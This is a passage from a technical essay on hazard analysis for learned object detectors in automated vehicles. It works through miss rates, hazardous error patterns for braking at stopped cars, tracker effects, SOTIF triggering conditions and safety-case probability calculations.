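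Restricting the requirement to critical objects is sensible, for the reason that made the miss rate on stopped cars more useful than the overall error rate. But Qi and colleagues give no value for X, and nothing else in the row determines one. A rough calculation shows what is missing. Say that a vehicle docks n times a year, each time past one critical object, that a share h of misses ends in a collision, and that the owner will accept c collisions a year. Then

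n × (1 − X) × h ≤ c, so X ≥ 1 − c / (n × h)

With 200 dockings a year, one collision for every ten misses and a limit of one collision in five years (c = 0.2), X must be at least 99%. For a vehicle that docks 2,000 times a year, X must be at least 99.9%. The same classifier, with the same labels and training, could therefore be accurate enough for the first vehicle but miss ten times too often for the second.

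Qi and colleagues are also inconsistent about which quantity X limits, writing "reliability" in one place and "accuracy/reliability" in another. Accuracy usually means the share of correct answers on a test set, while reliability depends on the operational profile. The detector with the raised-boot problem would meet a 99% requirement among the commuters but fail it among the breakdown trucks. Qi and colleagues sketch a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities, to connect their levels, but its numbers are only illustrative and do not determine X either.

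### Whether one answer can be degraded

A handbook from the American and German car-industry associations (AIAG and VDA) lists seven ways a function can fail: no function, partial, degraded, intermittent, unintended, exceeding and delayed. "Degraded" means a loss of performance over time. Campean and colleagues tested whether the list suits systems with AI components, using a cruise control that reads speed-limit signs, and proposed adding "early".

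They also concluded that "degraded" and "exceeding" do not apply to outputs that fall into categories. Brakes can lose a tenth of their force, but a sign reader that should output "60" can only give the right value, a wrong value or none. For such outputs, Campean and colleagues treat degraded information as an incorrect value and count it as a partial failure.

This is convincing for a single answer, but a detector's miss rate is a continuous quantity and can get worse. If manufacturers bring out cars with unfamiliar shapes, the rate might rise from 5% to 6% and then to 8% over a few years, with no change to the detector. Campean and colleagues quote a principle that resolves the conflict: engineers should measure a failure in the same unit as the function. If the function is to report the car in this frame, the unit is yes or no, so the result cannot be "degraded". That word does make sense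 when the function is to report at least 95% of stopped cars, because the unit is then a percentage. The team has to decide which function it is analysing before it picks a guide word.

Some recent analyses start from weaknesses in the model or its development. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) combine the hazard analysis of ISO 26262 with a security threat analysis, and apply both to limitations of neural networks such as poor robustness and a lack of generalisation. Torc's *Introducing the ML FMEA* (2025) looks for failures in the steps of building a model, starting with requests for data. These approaches can find problems that a list of wrong outputs would not reveal. But a lack of generalisation is a permanent property of a model, present even while a detector is finding every car on a sunny road, so it fits better as an explanation of a deviation than as the deviation itself.

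### Three trial rows for the braking detector

A team might ignore these difficulties and write performance directly into the deviation column. Suppose it specifies that the detector should find at least 95% of stopped cars, and it tries three entries. For each entry, the team must say whether anyone could observe the deviation at a given moment and what separates it from normal operation. Both questions are easy to answer for the cooling line.

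| Trial deviation | Design intent | Observable at a given moment? | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less accuracy | Find at least 95% of stopped cars | No | 5% misses, over a stated set of inputs |
| More confidence than warranted | About 90% of reports scored near 0.9 are real | No | A chosen gap between score and observed share |
| Accuracy falls in rain | Find at least 95% in all permitted weather | The rain is, but the extra misses are not | Rain and light at which misses pass 5% |

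#### Less accuracy

Accuracy is continuous, but that alone is not a reason to reject this row. Flow is also continuous, and "less flow" is a valid deviation. An engineer can calculate how much water the reactor needs and use a flow meter to check whether the pipe is carrying it.

No comparable meter exists for accuracy. A single missed car could come from a detector with a miss rate of 1% or 20%. To estimate the rate, engineers have to collect many encounters and find out what was on the road in each. They need roughly 300 independent encounters to tell a miss rate of 5% from one of 10%, with about a 5% chance of error in either direction. A vehicle that comes up behind two stopped cars a day would take five months to provide them. A fleet of 1,000 such vehicles would take less than four hours, plus the time to label the recordings.

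The fleet figure helps the team notice when the detector has become worse everywhere, for example after a software update. It would hide one vehicle with a dirty camera, because that vehicle's misses barely change the average. The 5% threshold is also less meaningful than the one for cooling water. Below a certain flow, the reaction produces heat faster than the water removes it, and the temperature climbs. Nothing comparable happens between a miss rate of 4.9% and one of 5.1%. The team can justify 5% only by working out how many crashes it would lead to.

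#### More confidence than warranted

Molloy and McDermid warn that learned models are often too confident about inputs that were rare in their training data, but none of their ten guide words concerns confidence. A single score cannot be too high in the way that a single pressure reading can, so "more", which seems the obvious guide word, is hard to apply. If a detector reports a car with a score of 0.9 and the lane is empty, the report was wrong, but the score may have been correct, because one in ten reports with that score should be wrong.

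A team can detect overconfidence only across a group of reports. In the earlier example, 340 of the 400 reports scored near 0.9 were real, about 20 fewer than expected. Chance alone would typically shift that number by about 6, so the shortfall is strong evidence of overconfidence. With 40 reports, the same percentages would give 34 real cars instead of the expected 36. That difference is well within ordinary variation, so the team could not tell whether the detector was overconfident.

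Rare inputs are therefore the worst case, because a model is most likely to be overconfident about them and engineers have the fewest examples for checking its confidence. A team could get a larger sample by grouping cars with raised boots together with ordinary cars, but the ordinary cars would then dominate the result.

How large a gap between reported and warranted confidence should count as a deviation depends on how the vehicle uses the score. If it brakes for everything above 0.5, it makes no difference whether a phantom car scores 0.7 or 0.9. A phantom that scores 0.55 when 0.45 is warranted makes the vehicle brake unnecessarily, although the gap is smaller. "More confidence than warranted" is a useful prompt to check calibration before release, but a driver or a monitoring program could not detect it from a single report.

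#### Accuracy falls in rain

The last row is more promising because a vehicle can detect rain. The engineers have already measured how much the miss rate rises in rain at dusk, so those conditions indicate that misses have become more likely, even if the vehicle detects none of them.

The team still needs to turn "rain" into a limit. Suppose that further tests at dusk give a miss rate of 3% on a dry road, plus two percentage points for every millimetre of rain per hour. The rate reaches 5% at 1 mm per hour and 17%, the figure from the original test, at 7 mm per hour. Because nobody can observe the miss rate on the road, the team can replace the limit of 5% misses with a limit of 1 mm of rain per hour, which a sensor can measure.

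This suggests rewriting the row. The detector is behaving as it did in the tests, but the weather has changed. The parameter can therefore be rainfall and the guide word "more", which makes the deviation "more than 1 mm of rain per hour at dusk". The higher miss rate moves to the consequence column, and the safeguards can include slowing down or handing control to the driver. Apart from the percentage, the row is then much like one in a hazard analysis of a chemical plant.

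The rewritten row works only for conditions that somebody has thought of, tested and found a way to sense. A raised boot lid on the car ahead also increases the miss rate, but a vehicle has no dedicated sensor for this. It would normally have to rely on the camera and the detector to find out that the boot is open, and in this situation the detector misses the car.

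## Which sequences of errors cause harm

A team has to record the consequences of each deviation, and a single missed frame usually has none to record. Suppose the vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s, 50 metres from where it plans to stop, and is braking gently at 1 m/s² for the stopped car. The detector then misses the car for a tenth of a second, and the vehicle speeds up slightly instead of braking. To stop in the same place, it now has to brake at 1.04 m/s², a difference nobody in the vehicle would notice.

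Many perception errors are harmless. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) used two public collections of driving recordings to calculate how hard a vehicle would have to brake or steer because of each error. Between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below the thresholds they chose for a critical error. An error rate counts those errors together with the dangerous ones.

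Czarnecki and Kuwajima make the consequence column usable again by replacing the single error with a sequence of errors. Their error model, STEAM (SOTIF Temporal Error and Failure Model), extends the account of causes and effects in ISO 21448, the standard on "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. STEAM introduces hazardous error patterns, which are classes of error sequences that can lead to hazardous behaviour, specified by size and timing. One such pattern sets a limit on the total time for which the detector misses the car during an approach, whether in one gap or several. The idea grew out of earlier work by Salay and colleagues, who paired a driving situation, such as a vehicle turning across the path of an oncoming car, with the sequences of misperceptions that would cause hazardous behaviour in it.

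A second contribution, MoSAFE (Model-based SOTIF Analysis of Failures and Errors), calculates which sequences belong in the pattern by working backwards from the vehicle's behaviour to the detector.

### Guide words for the vehicle

Czarnecki and Kuwajima first apply the HAZOP guide words to the vehicle's behavior. For braking, "no" means that braking is interrupted, "less" means that the vehicle brakes too little, and "more" means that it brakes so hard that the vehicle behind may run into it. Consequences are easier to find at this level because the laws of motion connect a lack of braking to a collision.

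Small deviations can be harmless here too. Suppose the vehicle always brakes 14% less than intended. Its planner, the software that determines when and how hard to brake, recalculates the necessary braking as the vehicle approaches the car, so the vehicle stops less than 2.5 cm beyond the intended point. Even with 50% less braking, it stops less than 2 metres beyond that point, which is safe if the intended point is 5 metres behind the car. The worked example covers a complete interruption of braking, which can do more damage.

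To keep the analysis manageable, STEAM sorts the conditions of a scenario by whether they affect the harm and whether they affect the sensors. The presence of the stopped car affects both, its colour affects only the camera image, and the grip of the road affects only the harm. The first stage of MoSAFE needs only the conditions that affect the harm, so the team can leave the many variations in colour and lighting until it tests the detector.

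### How long the vehicle can go without braking

In the worked example, the vehicle starts at 15 m/s (54 km/h), 117.5 metres from the stopped car. It plans to brake at 1 m/s² and stop 5 metres short, which takes 15 seconds. With one frame every 0.1 seconds, an approach has at most 150 frames, since any interruption in braking leaves the vehicle going faster and shortens the approach. At each step, the planner calculates

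required braking = v² / (2 × (d − 5))

where v is the speed in m/s and d is the distance to the car in metres. The brakes can deliver up to 8 m/s².

To simulate an interruption, Czarnecki and Kuwajima override the planner and make the vehicle accelerate at 1 m/s², or hold its speed if it is already travelling at 15 m/s. In one run they interrupt the braking twice, for 1.9 and 2.1 seconds. After the first interruption, the vehicle has to brake at 2 m/s² instead of 1 m/s². After the second, it brakes as hard as it can but still hits the car at 6 m/s.

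A single interruption of 2.39 seconds at the worst moment leads to the same impact speed. Czarnecki and Kuwajima rely on a theorem that one interruption can always do more damage than several with the same total length. They can therefore ignore how the interruptions are distributed and limit only their total length. The shortest total length that can lead to contact is 1.97 seconds.

A short calculation reproduces this figure. On the planned approach, a vehicle with speed v is v²/2 + 5 metres from the car. If it accelerates at 1 m/s² for τ seconds, it covers vτ + τ²/2 metres and reaches a speed of v + τ. It can only just avoid the car if the remaining distance equals its shortest braking distance:

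v²/2 + 5 − vτ − τ²/2 = (v + τ)² / (2 × 8)

The smallest τ that solves this equation is √(35/9), or 1.97 seconds, at a speed of about 2.5 m/s. The worst moment therefore comes near the end of the approach, when the vehicle is rolling slowly towards a car 8 metres ahead and starts to accelerate. At the beginning of the approach it could go without braking for almost 6.9 seconds and still stop in time.

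Longer interruptions can cause faster impacts. Czarnecki and Kuwajima assign the impacts to the four severity classes of ISO 26262, using crash statistics for belted people in the front seats.

| Severity class | Impact speed (m/s) | Total interruption (seconds) | Fewest 0.1-second steps |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| S0: no injuries | 0 to 5.3 | 1.97 to 2.29 | 19 |
| S1: light or moderate injuries | 5.3 to 7.8 | 2.29 to 2.76 | 23 |
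| S2: severe injuries | 7.8 to 10.3 | 2.76 to 3.57 | 28 |
| S3: life-threatening or fatal injuries | 10.3 to 15 | 3.57 to 7.83 | 36 |

Each row gives the worst result an interruption of that length could have. A 3-second interruption can cause a class S2 crash if it comes at a bad moment, but it does no harm at the start of the approach.

For class S3, Czarnecki and Kuwajima give a limit of 35 steps in one place, but their definition implies 36. The duration used to derive the limit, 3.57 seconds, also looks too long. In the same model, a vehicle that stops braking at 6.9 m/s, 29 metres from the car, hits it at 10.3 m/s after 3.37 seconds. If the speed threshold for the class is right, S3 crashes become possible from 34 steps. The same calculation confirms the other durations in the table.

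### Back through the planner and the tracker

The next task is to find which detector errors could interrupt the braking. The planner does not brake when its input shows an empty lane, so there is no braking in any step where the car is missing from that input.

A tracker between the detector and the planner links detections from successive frames into one object and keeps tracking that object through short gaps. A visible object can drop below the confidence threshold for one frame because of motion blur, a change of light or partial obstruction. *Albireo* (2026), a system for detecting objects in video, therefore keeps a recently confident detection for up to two consecutive misses. The tracker in the braking example drops the car only after a set number of consecutive misses.

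It is hard to describe exactly which sequences of misses get past a tracker. Czarnecki and Kuwajima avoid the problem by observing that their tracker can hide misses but never adds any. If the car is absent from the tracker's output for 19 steps, the detector must have missed it in at least 19 frames. Fewer than 19 misses in the 150 frames therefore cannot cause a collision in this scenario.

The team can now write the worksheet row as "stopped car missed in 19 or more of the 150 frames of an approach from 15 m/s", with "possible rear-end collision" as its consequence. The limit of 19 comes from calculating the consequence, so the team does not have to guess how many misses are too many.

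The deviation does not always lead to the consequence. A detector that misses every eighth frame reaches 18 or 19 misses in an approach, but a tracker that can bridge one or two missed frames compensates for every miss. Czarnecki and Kuwajima accept such false alarms because the pattern is simple to state and includes every dangerous sequence.

The backward analysis stops at the detector, because nobody can list all the images in which it will miss a car. Engineers have to test the detector instead and estimate how often the pattern occurs for different kinds of vehicle, road and weather. Czarnecki and Kuwajima argue that engineers can do this without finding the triggering condition behind each miss.

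The method also requires the parts to exchange signals that a person can interpret, such as a list of objects or a distance. Some newer driving systems consist mainly of neural networks that pass each other long lists of numbers that a person can't interpret. Czarnecki and Kuwajima say that the step from vehicle to detector does not work for these systems, although engineers can still calculate which interruptions in braking are dangerous.

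### How far to trust the limit

The limit of 19 is conservative. The calculation assumes that the vehicle accelerates during every interruption, that all the misses fall at the worst moment, and that the tracker compensates for none of them. The severity classes are also conservative because they treat the impact speed as the change in the vehicle's speed. In a collision between two cars of equal weight, the change is only about half the impact speed.

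Other assumptions make the example look safer than a real road. The vehicle has perfect measurements of its speed and its distance from the car, its sensors cover the whole approach, and it reacts without delay. The result also depends heavily on the planned gap. If the planned gap behind the car were 2 metres instead of 5, the equation above would give 1.25 seconds, and the limit would fall from 19 misses to 12 with the same detector.

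Czarnecki and Kuwajima checked the method against a complete driving system in a detailed simulator. The system had a laser scanner, a learned detector and a tracker that could bridge nine missed frames. They adjusted their model to this vehicle and included its reaction time. An undisturbed approach took up to 56 frames, and the model predicted that 16 misses or fewer would be safe.

They then deleted the car from the detector's output for 23 to 27 consecutive frames, at the worst moment according to the model, and ran each case 100 times. The vehicle never crashed with 23 missed frames, but it crashed in 17% of runs with 24 and in every run with 27. The model therefore underestimated the number of missed frames the vehicle could tolerate by seven, mainly because the simulated vehicle accelerated more gently than the model assumed. The sharp rise in crashes also gives the team a physical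 reason for its threshold, which the 5% limit on the miss rate lacked.

Based on these runs, Czarnecki and Kuwajima set the final limit for this vehicle at 24 misses in 56 frames, which gives up the model's safety margin. Even with no collisions in 100 runs, the true collision rate could be as high as about 3%. A more careful team could keep the model's limit and treat 17 misses as hazardous until it had run many more simulations.

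The assumption that a tracker never adds misses should be checked for each design. *Albireo* explains that some trackers delete an object after a miss and require several new detections before reporting it again. If the detector misses a car in one frame, such a tracker can omit the car for several frames.

*Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) describes the damage such a restart can do. In simulated highway driving, the vehicle ahead disappeared from perception for more than 0.4 seconds. When it reappeared, the controller treated it as a new object, and braking began 0.6 seconds late on average. The vehicles collided in 27.3% of runs. Stop-and-go traffic produced fewer collisions, but the gap shrank to less than a metre in 34.6% of runs, compared with 2.3% with normal perception. The 0.4 seconds does not contradict the 1.97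 seconds, because following a moving vehicle on a highway is a different scenario from approaching a parked one. A team therefore cannot apply a limit from one scenario or controller to another.

### One miss rate, three levels of risk

The detector's test report gives a miss rate of 5% per frame, and the hazardous error pattern is 19 or more misses in 150 frames. To work out from the miss rate how often this pattern will occur, the team has to know how the misses are distributed. The calculation below uses Czarnecki and Kuwajima's limit but does not come from them. It covers three invented detectors, each of which misses the car in 5% of frames overall.

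The first detector misses each frame with a probability of 5%, independently of the others. It misses 7.5 frames in an average approach, and the probability of at least 19 misses is

Σ C(150, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95¹⁵⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.0002

where the sum runs from k = 19 to 150, and C(150, k) is the number of ways to choose k frames out of 150. The second detector finds 95% of cars in every frame and misses the other 5% in every frame. Its probability is simply 0.05, about 260 times as high.

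The third detector misses 17% of frames in rain at dusk, which accounts for a quarter of approaches, and 1% on clear days, as in the earlier test report. Its misses are independent within each approach. In the rain it misses an average of 25 or 26 frames per approach, and it misses at least 19 in about 94% of approaches. On clear days it almost never misses that many. Over all approaches, the probability of at least 19 misses is 0.24.

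| How the misses are distributed | 19 or more misses in 150 frames | At least 9 misses in a row |
|---|---:|---:|
| Independent, 5% in every frame | 0.0002 | 0.0000000003 |
| Independent, 17% in rain at dusk and 1% on clear days | 0.24 | 0.000004 |
| 5% of cars missed in every frame | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The last column assumes a tracker that keeps tracking a car until the detector has missed it nine times in a row, roughly like the one in the simulator. Short gaps then do no harm, so scattered misses in the rain are much less dangerous than one would expect from their number. The tracker cannot help with a car that the detector never finds. With this tracker, the detector that misses some cars completely is therefore far more dangerous than the one that struggles in rain, although the latter looks like the worst of the three when judged by the number of misses. The 5% miss rate does not show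 this difference in danger.

In practice, misses do come in long runs. In one recording that Kaul and colleagues analysed, a detector missed a vehicle almost directly ahead for about 16 seconds, which is longer than the whole approach in the braking example.

Kaul and colleagues calculated that the missed vehicle required seemingly mild braking of at most 2.4 m/s², but they ran the detector on a recording in which the test vehicle slowed down regardless of the detector's output. A vehicle that relied on this detector might not have braked, and would then soon have needed to brake much harder. They therefore recommend their measures for finding errors worth investigating, not as a substitute for tests in which the vehicle acts on its own perception.

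*Following the Flow* (2026) reports a similar pattern for small objects filmed with event cameras, which record changes in brightness. The detectors used for comparison often switched between short periods with many detections and periods with few. The paper measures the longest run of consecutive misses as a share of the time the object was present. This measure would be more useful to the braking team than the miss rate because it indicates whether the tracker can bridge the gaps.

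The effects of false positives can also build up over time. In another recording, software reported a non-existent object about 20 metres ahead for 19 seconds. Kaul and colleagues calculated that the braking required in any single frame never exceeded 1.6 m/s², but that the vehicle would have slowed by about 26 km/h over the whole period.

### From one approach to an hour of driving

A probability per approach becomes a frequency when the team multiplies it by how often the vehicle makes such an approach:

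patterns per hour = probability of the pattern per approach × approaches per hour

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* describes BMW's safety process for a system that drives in motorway traffic jams. As an illustration, it assumes that the vehicle encounters a stopped car partly blocking its lane once every 50 hours. At that rate, the detector with independent misses would produce the pattern of 19 misses about once in 260,000 hours, and the detector that misses 5% of cars completely would produce it once in 1,000 hours.

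If the miss rate depends on the weather, the team does this calculation separately for each set of conditions and adds up the results.

The BMW framework continues the chain as far as injuries:

injuries per hour = encounters per hour × P(failure to react) × P(collision) × P(injury)

For the partly blocked lane, it assumes that a vehicle that fails to react always collides, and that one collision in ten is fatal. If the scenario may cause no more than one fatal crash in a billion hours, the vehicle can fail to react in only one of every two million encounters. If the team uses the pattern of 19 misses to estimate such failures, the detector with independent misses fails almost 400 times as often as the target allows. If the team allows for the tracker and counts runs of nine misses instead, the same detector meets the target easily. The detector that misses 5% of cars completely fails 100,000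 times as often as the target allows by either measure.

How often a situation arises can matter more than how well the detector handles it. Another example in the BMW framework is a tree that falls between the vehicle and the one in front, which is estimated to happen about six times in a billion hours. The risk would be small enough to accept even if the vehicle never reacted and a tenth of the collisions caused severe injuries, whereas for stopped cars one failure in a million would be too many.

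Some situations are continuous rather than a series of separate encounters. For example, a vehicle may follow a truck for half an hour, and a failure could occur at any time. For these cases, the framework multiplies the share of driving time spent in the situation by the number of failures per hour within it.

Simulation can help estimate how many errors end in a collision. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025) simulated 18,356 crossings of an intersection without traffic lights and altered the information passing from perception to control in 9,661 of them. Missed detections and delayed information significantly increased the odds of a collision. Linear drift, a kind of position error, reduced the distance to the nearest vehicle but did not significantly increase collisions. Czarnecki and Kuwajima avoid this estimate by assuming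 that every hazardous pattern ends in a crash, which is safe but may greatly overstate the risk.

In *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) take time into account when calculating the accident rate. Their simulated vehicle moves at random between eight states, defined by whether it is at an intersection, whether it is travelling fast and whether a hazard requires it to brake. They estimated most of the transitions from recordings of human drivers. When a hazard appears, the vehicle may detect it at once or overlook it for a while. When travelling fast between intersections, the vehicle takes 0.8 seconds on average to detect a hazard it first overlooked.

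If the vehicle overlooks one hazard in 1,000, the model gives a probability of about 0.1% for a serious accident within 9,100 hours of driving. If the vehicle overlooks one in 10,000, the probability is about a tenth of that. The same rate of overlooked hazards adds more to the risk of a serious accident on open stretches than at intersections, so Popov and colleagues advise developers to improve perception on open stretches first.

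Popov and colleagues also find that the length of the delay has very little effect on safety compared with mistakes by the planner. This result depends on their model, in which the accident rate after a late detection depends only on the vehicle's current state and is therefore the same whether the delay lasted 0.2 seconds or 2. That is why it seems to conflict with the braking example, in which a few tenths of a second separate a safe stop from a crash. They had no suitable data for these accident rates and tried a range of values. MoSAFE could help link the accident rate to the length of the delay when the car ahead is stopped, because it calculates how much harder the vehicle has to brake after each additional missed frame.

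## What replaces a located fault in the cause column

On the cooling line, the cause was a broken linkage, which a technician could find and replace. Nobody can open a learned detector and find the part that made it miss a car. Analysts have still had to fill in the cause column, and some of their entries are much more useful than others.

### What analysts have written so far

Molloy and McDermid analysed a camera system that keeps a vehicle centred in its lane. The system has to work out six things about the road and its own position on it, including where the lane markings are and how sharply the lane curves. For the first five (all except the predicted curve further ahead), their tables list 21 deviations, all with "incorrect interpretation of camera data" as a cause. The table below counts the four most common entries. The actions in the last column are illustrative.

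| Cause | Deviations, out of 21 | Action it supports |
|---|---:|---|
| Incorrect interpretation of camera data | 21 | Compare the output with another sensor |
| Camera value out of range | 21 | Reject impossible values in software |
| Malfunctioning camera | 17 | Repair or replace the camera |
| Environmental factors | 14 | Sense the weather and slow down |

Molloy and McDermid list "malfunctioning camera" as a cause where the system recognises too few lane markings but not where it recognises too many, presumably because a broken camera is more likely to miss a marking than to produce a false one. "Incorrect interpretation", by contrast, fits every deviation equally well. If the camera works and the system still recognises too few markings, it has misinterpreted the data by definition, so this entry mostly repeats the deviation.

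It does narrow the problem down to the software between the camera and the planner. That is enough to justify a cross-check between sensors, which Molloy and McDermid suggest as a requirement, because a radar can detect a car that the camera software missed, whatever the reason.

Elsewhere they divide a learned model's uncertainty by source, and these sources would make better entries in the cause column. A model can be uncertain because it fits its task imperfectly, because its input is poor, or because someone is using it outside its intended scope. A team could respond to a poor fit by retraining the model, to poor input by cleaning the camera lens, and to use outside the scope by restricting where the vehicle drives itself.

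Qi and colleagues look for causes earlier, in how people built the model. In one row, a network extracts features imprecisely, the cause is "less layers", and the mitigation is a deeper network. Another row gives the cause as a learning rate that is too large, so training changed the weights too much at each step. Both entries give an engineer something to do, but neither explains a particular error. The number of layers, for example, is the same whether the detector finds a car or misses it.

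Such a cause can explain part of a rate. Suppose the engineers correct the labels in the training data, retrain the detector several times, and find that it misses about 80 of the 2,000 test frames instead of 100. If retraining with the old labels still gives about 100 misses, the bad labels account for roughly a fifth of the rate. The engineers still cannot say which 20 misses the labels caused, because the detector may miss somewhat different frames after each training run.

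### Causes in the development process

The ML FMEA, published by Torc, devotes its whole worksheet to causes that arise in development. It adapts process FMEA, which manufacturers use to analyse the steps of making a product rather than the product itself. The process has eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback on the finished model. For each step, the template lists ways the step could go wrong, possible causes, and current good practice that might prevent them. Guide words such as "missing", "incorrect" and "too little" help the team think of causes.

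In one example, data arrives late, so developers train a model on the wrong season. Torc's remedy is to specify the season, time of day or precipitation when requesting the data. For the braking vehicle, the team could check the recording dates, notice that they all fall in summer, and order more recordings from foggy months. This resembles replacing the linkage, except that the team can do it before the detector exists.

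Other pairs in the template are less convincing. Torc recommends automatic tuning of the settings when the wrong algorithm was chosen, but tuning does not change the algorithm. For poorly prepared input features, it recommends documenting the transformations, which may help someone find the problem later but does not improve the features. Torc acknowledges that the method still needs a proof of concept, so there is no evidence yet that it lowers the error rate of any model.

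The occurrence score is also harder to interpret for a learned component than for a factory process. A factory may repeat a step thousands of times, so occurrence is the share of parts that come out wrong. A development team collects one dataset, trains a model on it, and copies the model into every vehicle. "Too little fog in the training data" is therefore true of either all the vehicles or none. Its score reflects how likely the team thinks the mistake is, and the team cannot convert it into a miss rate without testing the detector in fog.

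*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* connects development causes to errors through a weakness in the model. For example, an incomplete specification can leave a model unable to generalise well, which makes it miss objects. The paper gives measures for both links. A more balanced training set makes the weakness less likely, and a comparison with other sensor data can catch the misses that remain. The weakness is permanent but leads to misses only in some circumstances, for which ISO 21448 has a separate term.

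### Triggering conditions

ISO 21448 divides the cause into a lasting weakness and a passing circumstance. The weakness is a functional insufficiency, which can lie in the specification or in the performance of the system. As *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains, an insufficiency may produce hazardous behaviour in a specific circumstance, and the standard's name for that circumstance is a triggering condition. Applied to the braking vehicle, the chain might run as follows:

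1. The detector is poor at finding objects with low contrast (functional insufficiency).
2. Fog reduces the contrast between a car and the road (triggering condition).
3. The detector misses the car in many frames (error).
4. The vehicle does not brake (hazardous behaviour).
5. A stopped car is in the lane, so the lack of braking can do damage (hazardous event).
6. The vehicle hits the car, unless somebody manages to prevent it (harm).

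The first step contains a performance insufficiency. If the engineers had instead specified a detection range too short for the vehicle to stop in, the insufficiency would be in the specification, and even a detector that met it perfectly would not help.

The team can act at two points in this chain. It can retrain the detector to handle low contrast, or it can keep the vehicle out of fog. The chain also explains how a vehicle with a permanent weakness can drive safely for months.

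The standard suggests several ways to look for insufficiencies and triggering conditions. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) selects some of them for a vehicle's trajectory planner, including analyses of requirements, driving scenarios, dependencies between functions and field experience. Different methods can find the same condition, and none guarantees a complete list. The standard allows for this. As Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025) describe in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, it sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, and aims to reduce the risk from both known and unknown hazardous scenarios.

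Triggering conditions replace only some of the faults in the cause column. *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024) searched for triggering conditions with system-theoretic process analysis, which looks for unsafe control actions and their possible causes. The analysis produced 103 scenarios, of which only 55 had causes that might involve a triggering condition. The study filtered out the other causes, notably faults in control units and communication networks, which an engineer can locate and repair. It also found it unnecessary to separate errors in a controller's algorithm from defects in its model of the process, because the possible causes were indistinguishable.

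A trigger usually only makes a detector's errors more likely, although the word suggests a switch. If the detector misses the car in 41% of foggy frames, it still finds it in the other 59%, so fog alone does not explain why it missed the car in a particular frame. The team could keep adding details, such as a white car and a distance of 60 metres, until the description fitted only the failing frames. But the vehicle would hardly ever meet those exact circumstances again, so the description would be useless as a warning. The team therefore has to stop adding details at some point and state an error rate.

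### An error rate for each group of conditions

The third kind of entry dispenses with an explanation. The team divides all approaches to a stopped car into groups that do not overlap, such as clear weather and fog, and measures how often the dangerous pattern of misses occurs in each. The law of total probability combines the results:

P(M | S) = Σ P(M | S, Cⱼ) × P(Cⱼ | S)

Here S is the driving situation, M is the dangerous pattern of misses, and Cⱼ is the j-th group of conditions. The first factor depends on the detector and the second on where the vehicle drives.

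Salay and colleagues build this formula into ISCaP, a template for a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. Salay and colleagues noticed that such arguments often contained a claim about crashes at the top and a claim about detector accuracy at the bottom, with nothing to connect them. ISCaP connects them with a product:

P(crash from misses in S) = P(S) × P(M | S) × P(crash | M, S)

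They then split the middle factor by conditions that affect what the sensors perceive but not how the vehicle moves. They suggest choosing these conditions with CV-HAZOP, which applies guide words to the stages of computer vision to find ways those stages could be disturbed. Any conditions the team does not single out go into a leftover group called "nominal".

In Salay and colleagues' worked example, a vehicle limited to 40 km/h approaches a stopped car, which it must detect from laser scans. A crash requires at least 14 misses in an approach of up to 55 frames. They expected more misses in crowded scenes, defined as those with more than ten objects within 40 metres, and put these in a separate group.

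| | Crowded | Nominal |
|---|---:|---:|
| Share of scenes | 3.5% | 96.5% |
| Test frames with a car ahead | 67 | 1,479 |
| Measured miss rate | 4.5% | 5.2% |
| Miss rate with a 99% confidence margin | 11.0% | 6.7% |
| Probability of 14 or more misses, using the margin | 0.00206 | 0.0000115 |
| Contribution to the total | 0.0000886 | 0.0000112 |

The contributions also include a margin on how common each kind of scene is. They add up to about 0.0001 per approach, and 89% of that comes from crowded scenes. The detector's measured miss rate is slightly lower in crowds, but their contribution is large because that rate is based on 67 frames with three misses, which leaves it very uncertain. When the risk is calculated from the measured rates alone, crowded scenes account for less than 1% of it.

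The engineers should therefore collect more crowded frames before changing the detector. With 1,479 crowded frames and the same miss rate, the upper limit on the total would fall to about a ninth. If the cause column had contained only the word "crowds", the engineers would have set out to solve a problem they may not have.

The expectation about crowds may have been wrong because the test counted only misses of the car directly ahead with nothing in between, and other traffic cannot hide that car.

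The calculation treats the misses within each group as independent, a weakness that more data would not remove. Salay and colleagues consider this assumption appropriate for typical cars, but for an unusual car they expect one miss to be followed by more. They make a similar distinction between rain, which may disturb each frame separately, and a badly reflecting surface, which causes the same problem in every frame. To choose the right formula for a group, the team has to know something about why the detector fails there.

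### Fog in one approach out of ten

A simple invented case shows how much the grouping can matter. Say that 90% of approaches take place in clear weather, where the detector misses 1% of frames, and 10% in fog, where it misses 41%. The average is the familiar figure:

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 41% = 5%

The table applies the limit of 19 misses in 150 frames to each group and treats misses within a group as independent. The last row assumes a tracker that loses the car only after nine misses in a row.

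| | Clear | Fog | All approaches |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Share of approaches | 90% | 10% | 100% |
| Average misses in 150 frames | 1.5 | 61.5 | 7.5 |
| Share of all misses | 18% | 82% | 100% |
| Probability of 19 or more misses | about 10⁻¹⁵ | almost 1 | 0.1 |
| Probability of nine misses in a row | about 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.027 | 0.0027 |

Clear weather produces almost a fifth of the misses and practically none of the dangerous patterns. If the team had applied the average of 5% to every frame, it would have calculated a probability of 0.0002, about 500 times too low.

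The grouping also changes which improvement looks worthwhile. Halving the miss rate in clear weather would lower the average from 5% to 4.55% but leave the risk unchanged. Disabling self-driving in fog would exclude a tenth of these approaches and remove nearly all of the risk. The worksheet's cause entry could read "fog: 10% of approaches, 41% of frames missed", which supports an action almost as directly as the broken linkage did.

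Suppose the team had divided the approaches into day and night, with fog equally common in both. The miss rate would be 5% in each group, and treating misses as independent would again give 0.0002. The law of total probability would still hold, but the independence assumption would be badly wrong because the misses cluster in foggy approaches.

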